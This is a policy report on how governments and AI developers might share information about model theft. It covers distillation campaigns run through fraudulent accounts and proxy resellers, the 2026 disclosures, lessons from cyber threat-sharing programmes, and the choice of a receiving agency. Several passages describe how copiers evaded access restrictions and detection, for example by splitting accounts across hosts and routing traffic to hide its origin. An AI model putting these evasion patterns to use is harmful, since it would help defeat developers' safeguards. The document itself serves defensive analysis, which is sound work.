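# Government and industry consultation on AI model theft: how attack patterns and defences are shared

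## How AI models are copied, and who can see it happening

In consultation on AI model theft, governments and AI developers exchange information about attempts to copy the developers' models. This consultation took shape in the United States in 2025 and 2026, after American developers accused competitors, mostly Chinese, of collecting their models' answers in bulk through false accounts and using those answers to train rival systems. Each developer sees little beyond the traffic on its own service. Firms that host the models or resell access to them see other parts of the traffic, and governments hold intelligence that companies cannot gather.

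### Closed models and distillation

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish that file, and anyone with the hardware can then run the model. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send it text (a prompt) and get text back (an output), and a prompt and its output together are called an exchange. Individuals mostly do this through an app, often on a monthly subscription. Businesses tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts to the model with a key that identifies the account.

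Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Originally, the student typically trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities. A teacher might label a photograph 90% dog, 8% wolf and 2% cat, and the 8% gives the student information that the label "dog" alone does not. Customers of a closed language model normally get only finished text, so the meaning of distillation has widened. It now also covers sending a strong model many prompts, saving each with its output, and training a weaker model on the pairs, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

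*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses for the teacher's outputs. A developer can have the teacher write new training examples. It can collect the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and train the student on that. It can use the teacher to remove duplicates and errors from a dataset it already has. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at hard problems and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that shifts a model's parameters towards whatever earned a good score. The student need not imitate the teacher's text in this last use, which is one reason a defender cannot look for just one type of prompt.

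Most distillation is ordinary practice. Google distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and academics distil commercial models in their research with little objection. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk conceded in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

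Distillation is adversarial when the owner of a closed model has not permitted it. The three leading US developers treat using outputs to train a competing model as a breach of their terms of service, so a firm that plans to do so has reason to hide its identity. CNAS narrows the term to distillation for the benefit of a foreign adversary, though an American rival using false accounts would leave much the same traces.

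Weight theft means taking the parameter file itself, by breaking into the developer's systems or with an insider's help. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, says a leading model's file is several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to smuggle out. Anyone who obtains the file has the complete model and can modify it freely. Distillation doesn't provide the original model, but it lets a rival shorten or skip parts of its own training. The rival still needs chips, engineers and a model to train. Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "theft", partly because the distiller never gets access to anything behind the interface and because the clearer legal wrong is using false identities and evading bans.

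For an exchange of information the distinction matters because the traces end up in different hands.

| Activity | What the copier obtains | Signs it leaves | Who holds the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate distillation | Outputs, with permission | Heavy, repetitive prompting from a customer under its real name | The developer or cloud provider, which can ask the customer |
| Adversarial distillation | Outputs, without permission | Similar prompting spread over many accounts, shared payment details, network origins that do not fit the registered customer | Developers, cloud providers and resellers, each in part |
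| Weight theft | The parameter file | Unusual access to internal systems, a very large outbound transfer | The developer's security staff and whoever hosts its servers |

Prompts alone often do not distinguish the first two rows. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, includes a sample suspicious prompt that requests careful data analysis, as any business might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

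### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote to the House Select Committee on China, mainly about DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou. According to *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek staff had written code to collect model outputs automatically.

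In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that over a year Chinese actors had moved from harvesting reasoning to using pipelines that combined several uses of its models. It also said Chinese companies had come to rely on networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI placed most of the activity in China and some in Russia, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

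On 23 February, Anthropic reported a much larger total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese companies, with more than 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and more than 13 million from MiniMax. It claimed high confidence in each attribution, based on network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in DeepSeek's case, a trail to specific researchers. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

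Anthropic published totals and one approximated prompt, but no logs. Outsiders largely have to trust its attribution, although it has a commercial interest in the matter. The best support it offers is that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Bloomberg, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

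On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state newspaper Global Times.

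The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books in training. But distillation being common does not rebut the allegation about false accounts.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers outside government also doubted the American claims about that model because they saw a lack of evidence. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

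### What the counts can and cannot show

The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns ran, but over a single month that would be about 22 a day per account, which is plausible for a programmer who works with an AI assistant. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account, for example, would not have affected the average account.

The average hides a wide spread, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than 1,000, each of them made more than 3,400 exchanges on average. The other 23,000 or so then averaged around 570. So a limit on single accounts might have caught a good part of Moonshot's traffic and missed most of the remaining 13 million exchanges. (Anthropic also mentions one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute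 for AI Policy and Strategy, counts these among the 24,000, which Anthropic's wording does not establish.)

All of these figures count attempts at extraction. It is much harder to determine how much any rival model improved as a result. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS compares the two estimates and concludes that even a third of the tokens in the exchanges would be orders of magnitude more than DeepSeek used in that stage.

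An equal split is wrong for DeepSeek, however. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three, yet its models are among China's most powerful. One possible reply is that Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

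Properly measuring how much distillation improves a model would require training the same base model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because the Chinese developer holds the base model and its training data, the distilled data is spread across American hosts, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks the gain is real, because capable firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless, and because Epoch AI's limited measurements of publicly available distilled models found better scores on specific benchmarks. IAPS is more cautious about the size of the effect, since a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student model's earlier training.

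Toner judges that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they keep up. The public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and place distillation at the core of these companies' strategy, a view that may rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

### Who sees what

CNAS sorts the evidence of a campaign into four kinds: the content of the prompts, the identity and payment details behind an account, the network origin of the traffic, and the pattern of use over time. A developer can see all four on its own service. Anthropic could notice, for instance, that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. But it cannot see what the same people do on OpenAI's service, and it may see little of how its own model is used when someone else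 hosts it.

Cloud providers, rather than developers, often hold the records of how a model is used. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their cloud platforms, including models from other developers. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon Web Services sends prompts and payment to Amazon, which guarantees that it will not share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Businesses have good privacy reasons to want that guarantee, but it means that the cloud provider holds the full record while the developer, which has the strongest motive to study it, may see almost nothing. The provider has a weaker motive because it earns money from whichever models are popular, and the large cloud platforms also host the openly published models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

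Routing services such as OpenRouter are legitimate intermediaries that give software developers one connection to many models. They can forward requests under their own credentials, so the host sees the router instead of the customer. The router keeps the record that ties a request to a person and has no obligation to share it.

Proxy resellers, which US agencies call "transfer stations", sell access to people whom the developer excludes. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so demand for resold access there is large. Most of it is for everyday tasks such as coding, translation and drafting, and distillation traffic is mixed in. A reseller that forwards requests could in principle see the prompts, who the customer is and where they are, but its business depends on concealing the customer's identity and location from the developer. Other resellers only sell credentials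 and may know very little about their customers. The House Select Committee on China describes one wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers, so several sellers may stand between a developer and the real user. None of them can hide the prompts from the developer, because the prompts have to reach the model to get an answer.

Intelligence agencies watch the attackers. CNAS wants the NSA to tell companies what they cannot find out for themselves, such as who is behind an anonymous credential, which networks the resellers use, and whether campaigns against different developers show signs of coordination. But the government lacks the companies' detailed records of accounts and prompts.

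Attackers exploit these gaps. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point. If a campaign divides 300 accounts evenly among OpenAI's own API, Microsoft and Amazon, each host sees what could pass for 100 unrelated customers. The three would have to compare their records to find the common payment details or timing, which is the basic reason for sharing information. In one small example of sharing that worked, Anthropic used other companies' observations to confirm some of its attributions.

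Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes another route: foreign actors have also been buying logs of conversations that third parties held through legitimate accounts. Sharing information would do less against this route. The conversations can look normal to the developer and the cloud provider because they were normal when they took place, and the logs are sold afterwards, outside both companies' platforms.

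## What earlier cyber threat-sharing arrangements achieved

Companies faced the same problem with hackers long before language model distillation. A bank under attack could see little beyond its own network, although what it saw might have helped protect the next bank the attacker targeted. Since 1998, US governments have tried to get companies to share what they know through member-run centres, an automated feed of technical data and a joint planning body. The results are mixed. The automated feed, which is by far the best documented publicly, lost about two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

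### Member-run centres

In May 1998 a presidential directive told federal officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to create private information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) explains that members would tell one another about security breaches and how to prevent them, and that the centre would also pass on information from government agencies. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes failed attacks in the information to be shared. For an AI developer, those would include batches of fake accounts that it blocked at sign-up.

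In broad terms, a bank that spots a new attack reports it to FS-ISAC, the financial sector's threat-sharing centre. Analysts there check the report and send it to the other members, without the bank's name if the bank prefers. Each member then decides for itself whether to block anything.

Government intelligence can also reach banks through the Treasury. *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspector general of the US intelligence community (IC OIG), describes a Treasury office that collects intelligence on cyber threats to financial firms. Most of it comes from the department's own intelligence staff and some from law enforcement. The office rewrites the material without the classified parts and sends it to the sector once the intelligence staff have verified the new version. Banks can then act on the warning without employing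 anyone with a security clearance.

There is little public evidence on how well ISACs work. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. That was only four years after the directive, so the results may reflect how new the centres were more than how they were designed. Some later evidence is more favourable, though anecdotal. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan who used paid threat intelligence. Nine of them also used information from sharing communities, a category that includes ISACs. One, who led threat intelligence at an oil and gas company, quite often heard things from other companies in the sector before hearing them from paid vendors.

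### CISA's automated exchange

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to meet a requirement of the 2015 Act. It is free and voluntary, and software does most of the sharing.

A participant describes an indicator, such as a network address that distributes malicious software, in a standard format called STIX and sends the file to CISA. An automated check looks for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA removes the contributor's name, adds a score reflecting its opinion of the indicator, and sends the indicator to the other participants' systems in real time. Recipients can filter indicators by score and load the ones they keep into their security tools. Federal agencies can also contribute to a collection that only other federal agencies receive, and some contribute only to that collection.

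The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) must review this work every two years. The counts below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | no figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
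| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

In a 2024 audit, the inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and retain contributors, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why. It planned an online marketplace to advertise the service, then reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. One major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research.

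The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Participation fell from 304 to 150 between the 2020 and 2021 counts, before CISA paused its outreach or upgraded the system in March 2022. Federal and other participants both fell by about half or more in that year, which looks more like the result of a single event than of slowly fading interest. Weak outreach explains why few newcomers replaced those who left, but it is less clear why an organisation would give up a free feed it already had.

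Poor information quality is one plausible reason participants left. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended better information, more staff and system upgrades. DHS OIG (2022), which covered 2019 and 2020, found that participation was growing but CISA had made limited progress on quality. The complaints about quality therefore came before participants left, but that doesn't prove poor quality caused them to leave.

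The number of indicators depended heavily on single contributors. One federal agency had been supplying about 9 million of them, but it stopped in 2022 because of security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. Its exit accounts for nearly all of that year's 9.1 million drop in the total. CISA gave the departure as part of the explanation, as FedScoop reported in *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

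The recovery in 2024 also came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began to pass on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total would have grown from 1.05 million in 2023 to about 1.45 million in 2024, far less than the tenfold overall increase. These totals add the collections together, so an indicator that went into both probably counts twice.

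IC OIG is more favourable and concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. It covers AIS as well as the information agencies exchanged by email, in written reports and face to face. The Treasury, which keeps the banks informed, did not use AIS to receive indicators.

It is hard to say whether AIS prevented many attacks. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. They found the service useful, but satisfied participants are likely to be the ones who reply. The auditors also checked 17 unclassified indicators from each year and judged that CISA had shared them promptly. Neither exercise shows what recipients did with the indicators.

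AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is in the range of a commercial subscription, for which Bouwman and colleagues found that leading vendors charged $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The cost per organisation that benefits is probably lower, because some participants are ISACs that can relay the information to their own members.

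CISA officials told the auditors that participants worry less about the volume of indicators than about picking out the ones relevant to their sector. Some avoid uncategorised data altogether. AIS has no collections for individual sectors, so some agencies that are allowed to share only within their own sector cannot use it. An exchange that dealt only with AI model theft would avoid most of this problem.

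Sharing classified information has had less encouraging results. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024 it shared none, after concluding that the technology and staff cost more than the results justified. CNAS's proposal that the NSA tell developers who is behind anonymous accounts could face the same problem. The Treasury's method of rewriting intelligence for general use looks like a better model, if the rewritten versions keep enough detail.

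### Joint planning

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 so that government and companies could plan together before and during an attack. When a company brings a lead, analysts from agencies and other companies add what they know, and the group may produce a joint warning or a plan for who does what. Participants can also ask each other questions they couldn't put to an automated feed, such as whether two suspicious networks belong to the same reseller.

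There are no yearly figures for the Collaborative like those for AIS, and what is public is mostly criticism. The Record reported that in June 2024 an advisory committee demanded changes after several participants complained to Politico. The participants said the initiative was mismanaged, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts. Because they were anonymous, their complaints are weak evidence of how common the problems were. But the complaints are plausible given the design, because joint planning takes skilled people's time, and if the host has too few of them, companies send in tips and hear nothing back.

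Some large companies have started to plan without waiting for the government. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026) reports that the alliance's main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, and links its launch to operators losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them.

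### How much one feed adds to another

Sharing is only worthwhile if the participants know different things. Researchers who compared threat feeds, the lists of indicators that companies subscribe to, found very large differences between them.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) analysed 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses, mainly from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were public, some were commercial, and others came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies share threat data. It grouped the feeds by type of threat and found that most addresses in each group appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for scanning (probing many machines for weak points), 88% for password guessing, and over 97% for each of the other four groups, which were malware, botnets, exploits and spam.

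These feeds cover very different parts of the internet, so perhaps that is not too surprising. Bouwman and colleagues ran a harder test with two market-leading vendors, comparing only their indicators for 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. They first had to match the groups' names, because vendors invent their own for the same group. Average overlap was 2.8% for network addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for fingerprints of malicious files. The highest single result was 21%.

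In the vendors' feeds from the second half of 2018, vendor 2 listed 13% of vendor 1's indicators, and vendor 1 listed 1.3% of vendor 2's. This small overlap could mean that sharing is very valuable, because each vendor has indicators the other lacks. It could also mean that both miss most malicious activity. A rough calculation supports both readings. If both vendors had drawn at random from one common pool of malicious activity, vendor 2 would have seen about 13% of the pool and vendor 1 about 1.3%, and together they would have missed around 86%.

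The draws were not random, because each vendor sees its own customers' networks. If those customers face different attacks, the true gap is smaller. But two vendors that pool their data can still miss a large share of attacks.

Hosts may find more overlap in their data on distillation, since attackers want the outputs of a few leading models and resellers may offer several of them. But if a campaign splits its accounts between hosts, comparing account identifiers alone might show almost no overlap, even though all the hosts faced the same attacker.

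The commercial feeds were slow. When the two vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, though this figure is based on only 44 shared indicators. Li and colleagues found that larger feeds were not always faster. One ThreatExchange feed with about 6,000 scanning addresses kept pace with several feeds that added more than ten times as many new addresses a day. A small exchange among AI developers therefore need not be slow.

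Li and colleagues also found many errors. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was unreachable on the internet when the feed first listed it, although some spam feeds probably include such addresses on purpose. Twenty-one feeds contained addresses belonging to popular websites. One commercial malware list contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. A company that blocked every address on that list would have prevented its staff from reaching many legitimate sites.

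AI developers would face a similar problem with routing services and virtual private networks. One network address may carry traffic from both a distillation campaign and several hundred ordinary programmers. An account's use of such an address can justify a closer look, but seldom a ban.

### What buyers do with the information

The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, so they preferred small, carefully selected threat feeds that produced few false alarms. Surprisingly, hardly any of them mentioned the attacks that such a feed might miss, and cost mattered little to them.

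Besides loading indicators into detection systems, they used the material to understand the threats they faced, inform business decisions, run staff awareness programmes and search their own networks for intruders. Ten of the 14 listed written reports among the products they received, and the same number listed indicators. A manager at a company that monitors other firms' networks described phoning customers at two in the morning about alerts that often turned out to be false. The customer then wants to know why the alarm went off, and a network address alone doesn't explain it.

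Eight of the 14 listed requests for information among the services they received. A customer who reads about a threat can ask the vendor's analysts whether they have seen it in a particular industry or country. Contracts typically allow about ten such questions a year, though vendors were often willing to help without a formal request. These exchanges are more like those in an ISAC or a planning group than like an automated feed.

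Fourteen people, eleven of them in the Netherlands, are too few to represent the whole market, and all of them worked for organisations that could afford expensive subscriptions. The leading AI developers can probably afford them too. They have money and data, but their investigators' time is likely to be scarcer than either. A developer that sends its rivals 24,000 account identifiers with no explanation may create more work than it saves.

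### Why a company may listen but not talk

Free-riding means benefiting from a common effort without contributing to it. Gordon and colleagues use a simple model to show why it threatens any voluntary exchange of security information.

Two firms belong to a sharing organisation. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security, and a breach would cost it L₁. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of what it learns, where 0 means nothing and 1 means everything. P is the probability that firm 1 suffers a breach. It falls as firm 1 spends more, and it also falls as θ₂x₂ rises, which is the part of firm 2's spending that helps firm 1. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

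P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Each extra dollar buys a little less protection than the one before. Firm 1 stops spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

In the simplest version of the model, information from the other firm replaces some of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each then needs to spend only $6.67 million, because the information it receives is worth the remaining $3.33 million. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

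If firm 1 stops sharing but firm 2 continues, firm 2 no longer gets any help and goes back to spending $10 million. What firm 2 shares is worth half of that to firm 1, which can cut its own spending to $5 million.

| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both share half | $6.67 million | $6.67 million |
| Only firm 2 shares | $5 million | $10 million |
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |

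Firm 1 gains by withholding because firm 2 then has to do more security work, and firm 1 gets half the benefit. Firm 2 can reason the same way. If both withhold, they share nothing and lose all the savings. Gordon and colleagues prove that this also happens in a more general version of the model when the firms are free to choose how much to share.

Forcing the firms to share does not completely solve the problem. Each firm still ignores how its security spending benefits the other, so they spend less than would be best for both. Sharing can even make a firm slightly less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives help cuts its own spending so far that its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off overall because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss. A government that wants to stop model theft, and not just make defence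 cheaper, might still consider this a worse outcome.

In the model, firms withhold reports in the hope that a competitor will hire more analysts, which is probably a rare motive among security managers. Gordon and colleagues mention more familiar motives that make the problem worse, such as fear of harming the firm's reputation or giving other members an advantage. The model also covers only one round of sharing, whereas real firms deal with each other repeatedly and can stop helping a member that never contributes.

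### What might change the incentives

Gordon and colleagues work out one remedy in detail. The sharing organisation charges each firm for the losses the other actually suffers. It also pays each firm a fixed subsidy equal to the other's expected losses if both shared everything and spent the right amount. Each firm therefore loses money when the other suffers a breach, which gives it a financial reason to warn the other. If both behave as intended, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average.

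This would be close to impossible for distillation, because someone would have to verify each developer's losses. Nobody can yet measure how much a rival's model improved by training on the copied outputs, let alone how much business the developer lost as a result.

The paper also suggests subsidies that depend on how much a firm shares, government-subsidised insurance, variable membership fees, and regulation. It warns that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches, and that someone would have to audit what members report. The AIS figures show that if CISA had paid for each indicator in 2024, most of the money would have gone to one company, whatever its indicators were worth. Paying for reports that other members used would be more sensible, but harder to administer.

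A simpler option for a small group of developers is to give detailed reports only to members that contribute them, and a summary to the others. With only a few members, everyone can see who contributes.

Conditional access gives cloud providers and routing services much less reason to share. They often hold the records that would reveal a campaign, but the stolen capabilities belong to someone else, so losing access to reports may not worry them much. A developer could instead require help with investigations in its contracts with them, or a government could require it by law. The 2015 Act's liability protection makes sharing less risky, but it gives no incentive to companies that would rather only receive information.

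### Where AI developers differ

Gordon and colleagues assume that one firm's breach does not affect the other's profits. They acknowledge that a firm would have a further reason to withhold information if it gained from a competitor's breach. This assumption matters a lot for AI developers because they compete directly, so a breach at one could raise or lower another's profits.

If a Chinese company distils OpenAI's model and sells the result cheaply, Anthropic and Google lose customers to it too, so they have a better reason to warn OpenAI than one bank has to warn another about stolen customer records. But attackers also move around, and MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model suggests it went wherever the outputs were best. A developer with better defences than its rivals may simply push attackers towards them, and would lose that advantage by sharing its methods.

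Developers will probably share indicators more readily than detection methods. Indicators such as a reseller's payment details are easy to pass on and soon go out of date. A detection method may have taken months to build, and competitors can learn something from it about how the developer's systems work.

Having so few developers makes trust easier to build but anonymity harder to keep. CISA can remove a contributor's name from an indicator, which offers some protection among more than a hundred participants. Among four or five developers, a report of prompts aimed at one model's style of reasoning reveals its source. A developer that fears embarrassment would need an agreement about how the others may use its report. An exchange this small would also depend on one or two large contributors, as AIS did, and could do little to change that.

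In distillation the attacker uses the company's product, often as a paying customer, rather than breaking into its network as in a typical intrusion. This can give the developer unusually good evidence, but the evidence consists of customer records. Payment details and email addresses are the kind of data that the automated check in AIS sends to a human reviewer, so an exchange of distillation reports could not be fully automated without different rules on personal data. Mistakes are also more serious, because a developer that acts on a bad indicator may ban a legitimate customer.

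Delay also does more harm to an AI developer than to a bank. A bank that receives an indicator a month late can still search its records and clean the infected computer or change the stolen passwords. A developer can close the accounts, but it cannot get the outputs back, and the rival may already have trained on them. Late reports can still help to identify who was responsible and to prepare for the next campaign. A warning would have to reach the other developers within days, perhaps hours, to interrupt a campaign like MiniMax's.

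## Choosing the agency that receives the reports

When a developer detects a campaign, a government agency has to receive its report, decide who else needs it and answer the developer's questions. Five US bodies could plausibly do this: the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the department's centre for testing AI models, CISA, the NSA and the FBI. Companies have most reason to be careful with agencies that can punish a copier, because those agencies can often punish the companies too. In late November 2026 the choice was still open, and a White House task force was reviewing how agencies learn about AI breaches.

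### What each candidate can see and do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive American technology. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, and American suppliers then generally need a licence to sell to it. Being listed is a serious threat to a Chinese developer that still needs foreign chips to train its models. BIS knows who has applied for export licences and whom its agents suspect of breaking the rules. It does not routinely see the traffic on a model, so it would depend on companies to tell it about distillation.

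The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and cannot punish anyone. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI unreleased versions of their models, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to tportal's *Američke vlasti provjeravat će američku umjetnu inteligenciju*, a Croatian report based on CNN's coverage. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House also asks CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

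CAISI could test a new Chinese model alongside several American ones and look for signs of copying, such as odd mistakes that two models share. Shared mistakes would be weak evidence on their own, because text written by American models is all over the internet and can end up in anyone's training data. CAISI would also know nothing about the accounts or payments behind a campaign unless a company told it. But its staff would probably understand a developer's report better than most officials would. CNAS (2025) warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

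CISA has the most experience of receiving reports from companies, removing the senders' names and passing the reports on. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it has no power to penalise a Chinese AI company.

The NSA collects foreign communications, so it might see a campaign from the attacker's side. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to work with companies on protecting AI systems. The NSA cannot fine or arrest anyone, and it classifies much of what it knows. A developer may also be reluctant to give an intelligence agency the records of its customers abroad.

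The FBI can use subpoenas and search warrants to follow a payment from a false account to a reseller, and federal prosecutors can then bring charges. Most of the people who run these campaigns are probably in China, where US courts cannot reach them, though some resellers and payment firms may be in the United States. An investigation can take months, and agents may want a developer to keep quiet or even leave suspicious accounts open. Other developers, however, need a warning the same day.

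| Possible host | What it can see for itself | Whom it can punish | Why a company might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export licences, suspected breaches of export rules | Foreign copiers and American exporters | It also regulates the companies that would report |
| CAISI | Some American models before release, Chinese models once available | Nobody | Its tests could become part of a review that delays releases |
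| CISA | Threat reports from companies, attacks on federal networks | Nobody, in a distillation case | It has lost staff and influence |
| NSA AI Security Center | Foreign communications | Nobody | Customers may fear surveillance, and little may come back |
| FBI | Bank, network and reseller records, by legal order | People and firms within reach of US courts | The company's records may become evidence |

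The FBI seems the natural first agency to contact about weight theft, because the crime is clear, there is evidence to preserve, and a suspect may be in the country. Choosing an agency for reports of distillation is harder.

### Enforcement against candour

Companies may send fewer and vaguer reports to an agency with enforcement powers than to a standards body. But the agency can act on the reports it receives, while a standards body can only tell someone else about whoever copied the model.

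Developers should worry about an agency's power over their own business. They do not seem worried about getting copiers into trouble, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies by name. Gold reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House had restricted new models through measures that included an export-control ban on Anthropic, which it eventually lifted. Officials who read a detailed distillation report learn that thousands of foreign users got past the developer's safeguards. They might punish the copier, but they might also decide that the model needs tighter controls.

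Cloud providers and routing services have even more reason to be careful. A provider that searches its records may find that it has been serving a Chinese company it should have turned away, and if it tells BIS, it may be reporting its own possible breach. An agency with enforcement powers could therefore fail to receive the records that developers most need from others.

CAISI's record with developers is encouraging, because an unreleased model is arguably more sensitive than a list of suspicious accounts. But the three companies agreed to share their models under some pressure, as the White House was moving towards a formal review of new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a system under which developers would submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. If CAISI's tests decided when a company could release a product, the company would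 have much the same reason to be cautious with CAISI as it has with BIS. CAISI and BIS also answer to the same Commerce Secretary, and pending bills would give both Commerce and NIST duties on model theft. A company could reasonably wonder whether anything it tells one agency will reach the other.

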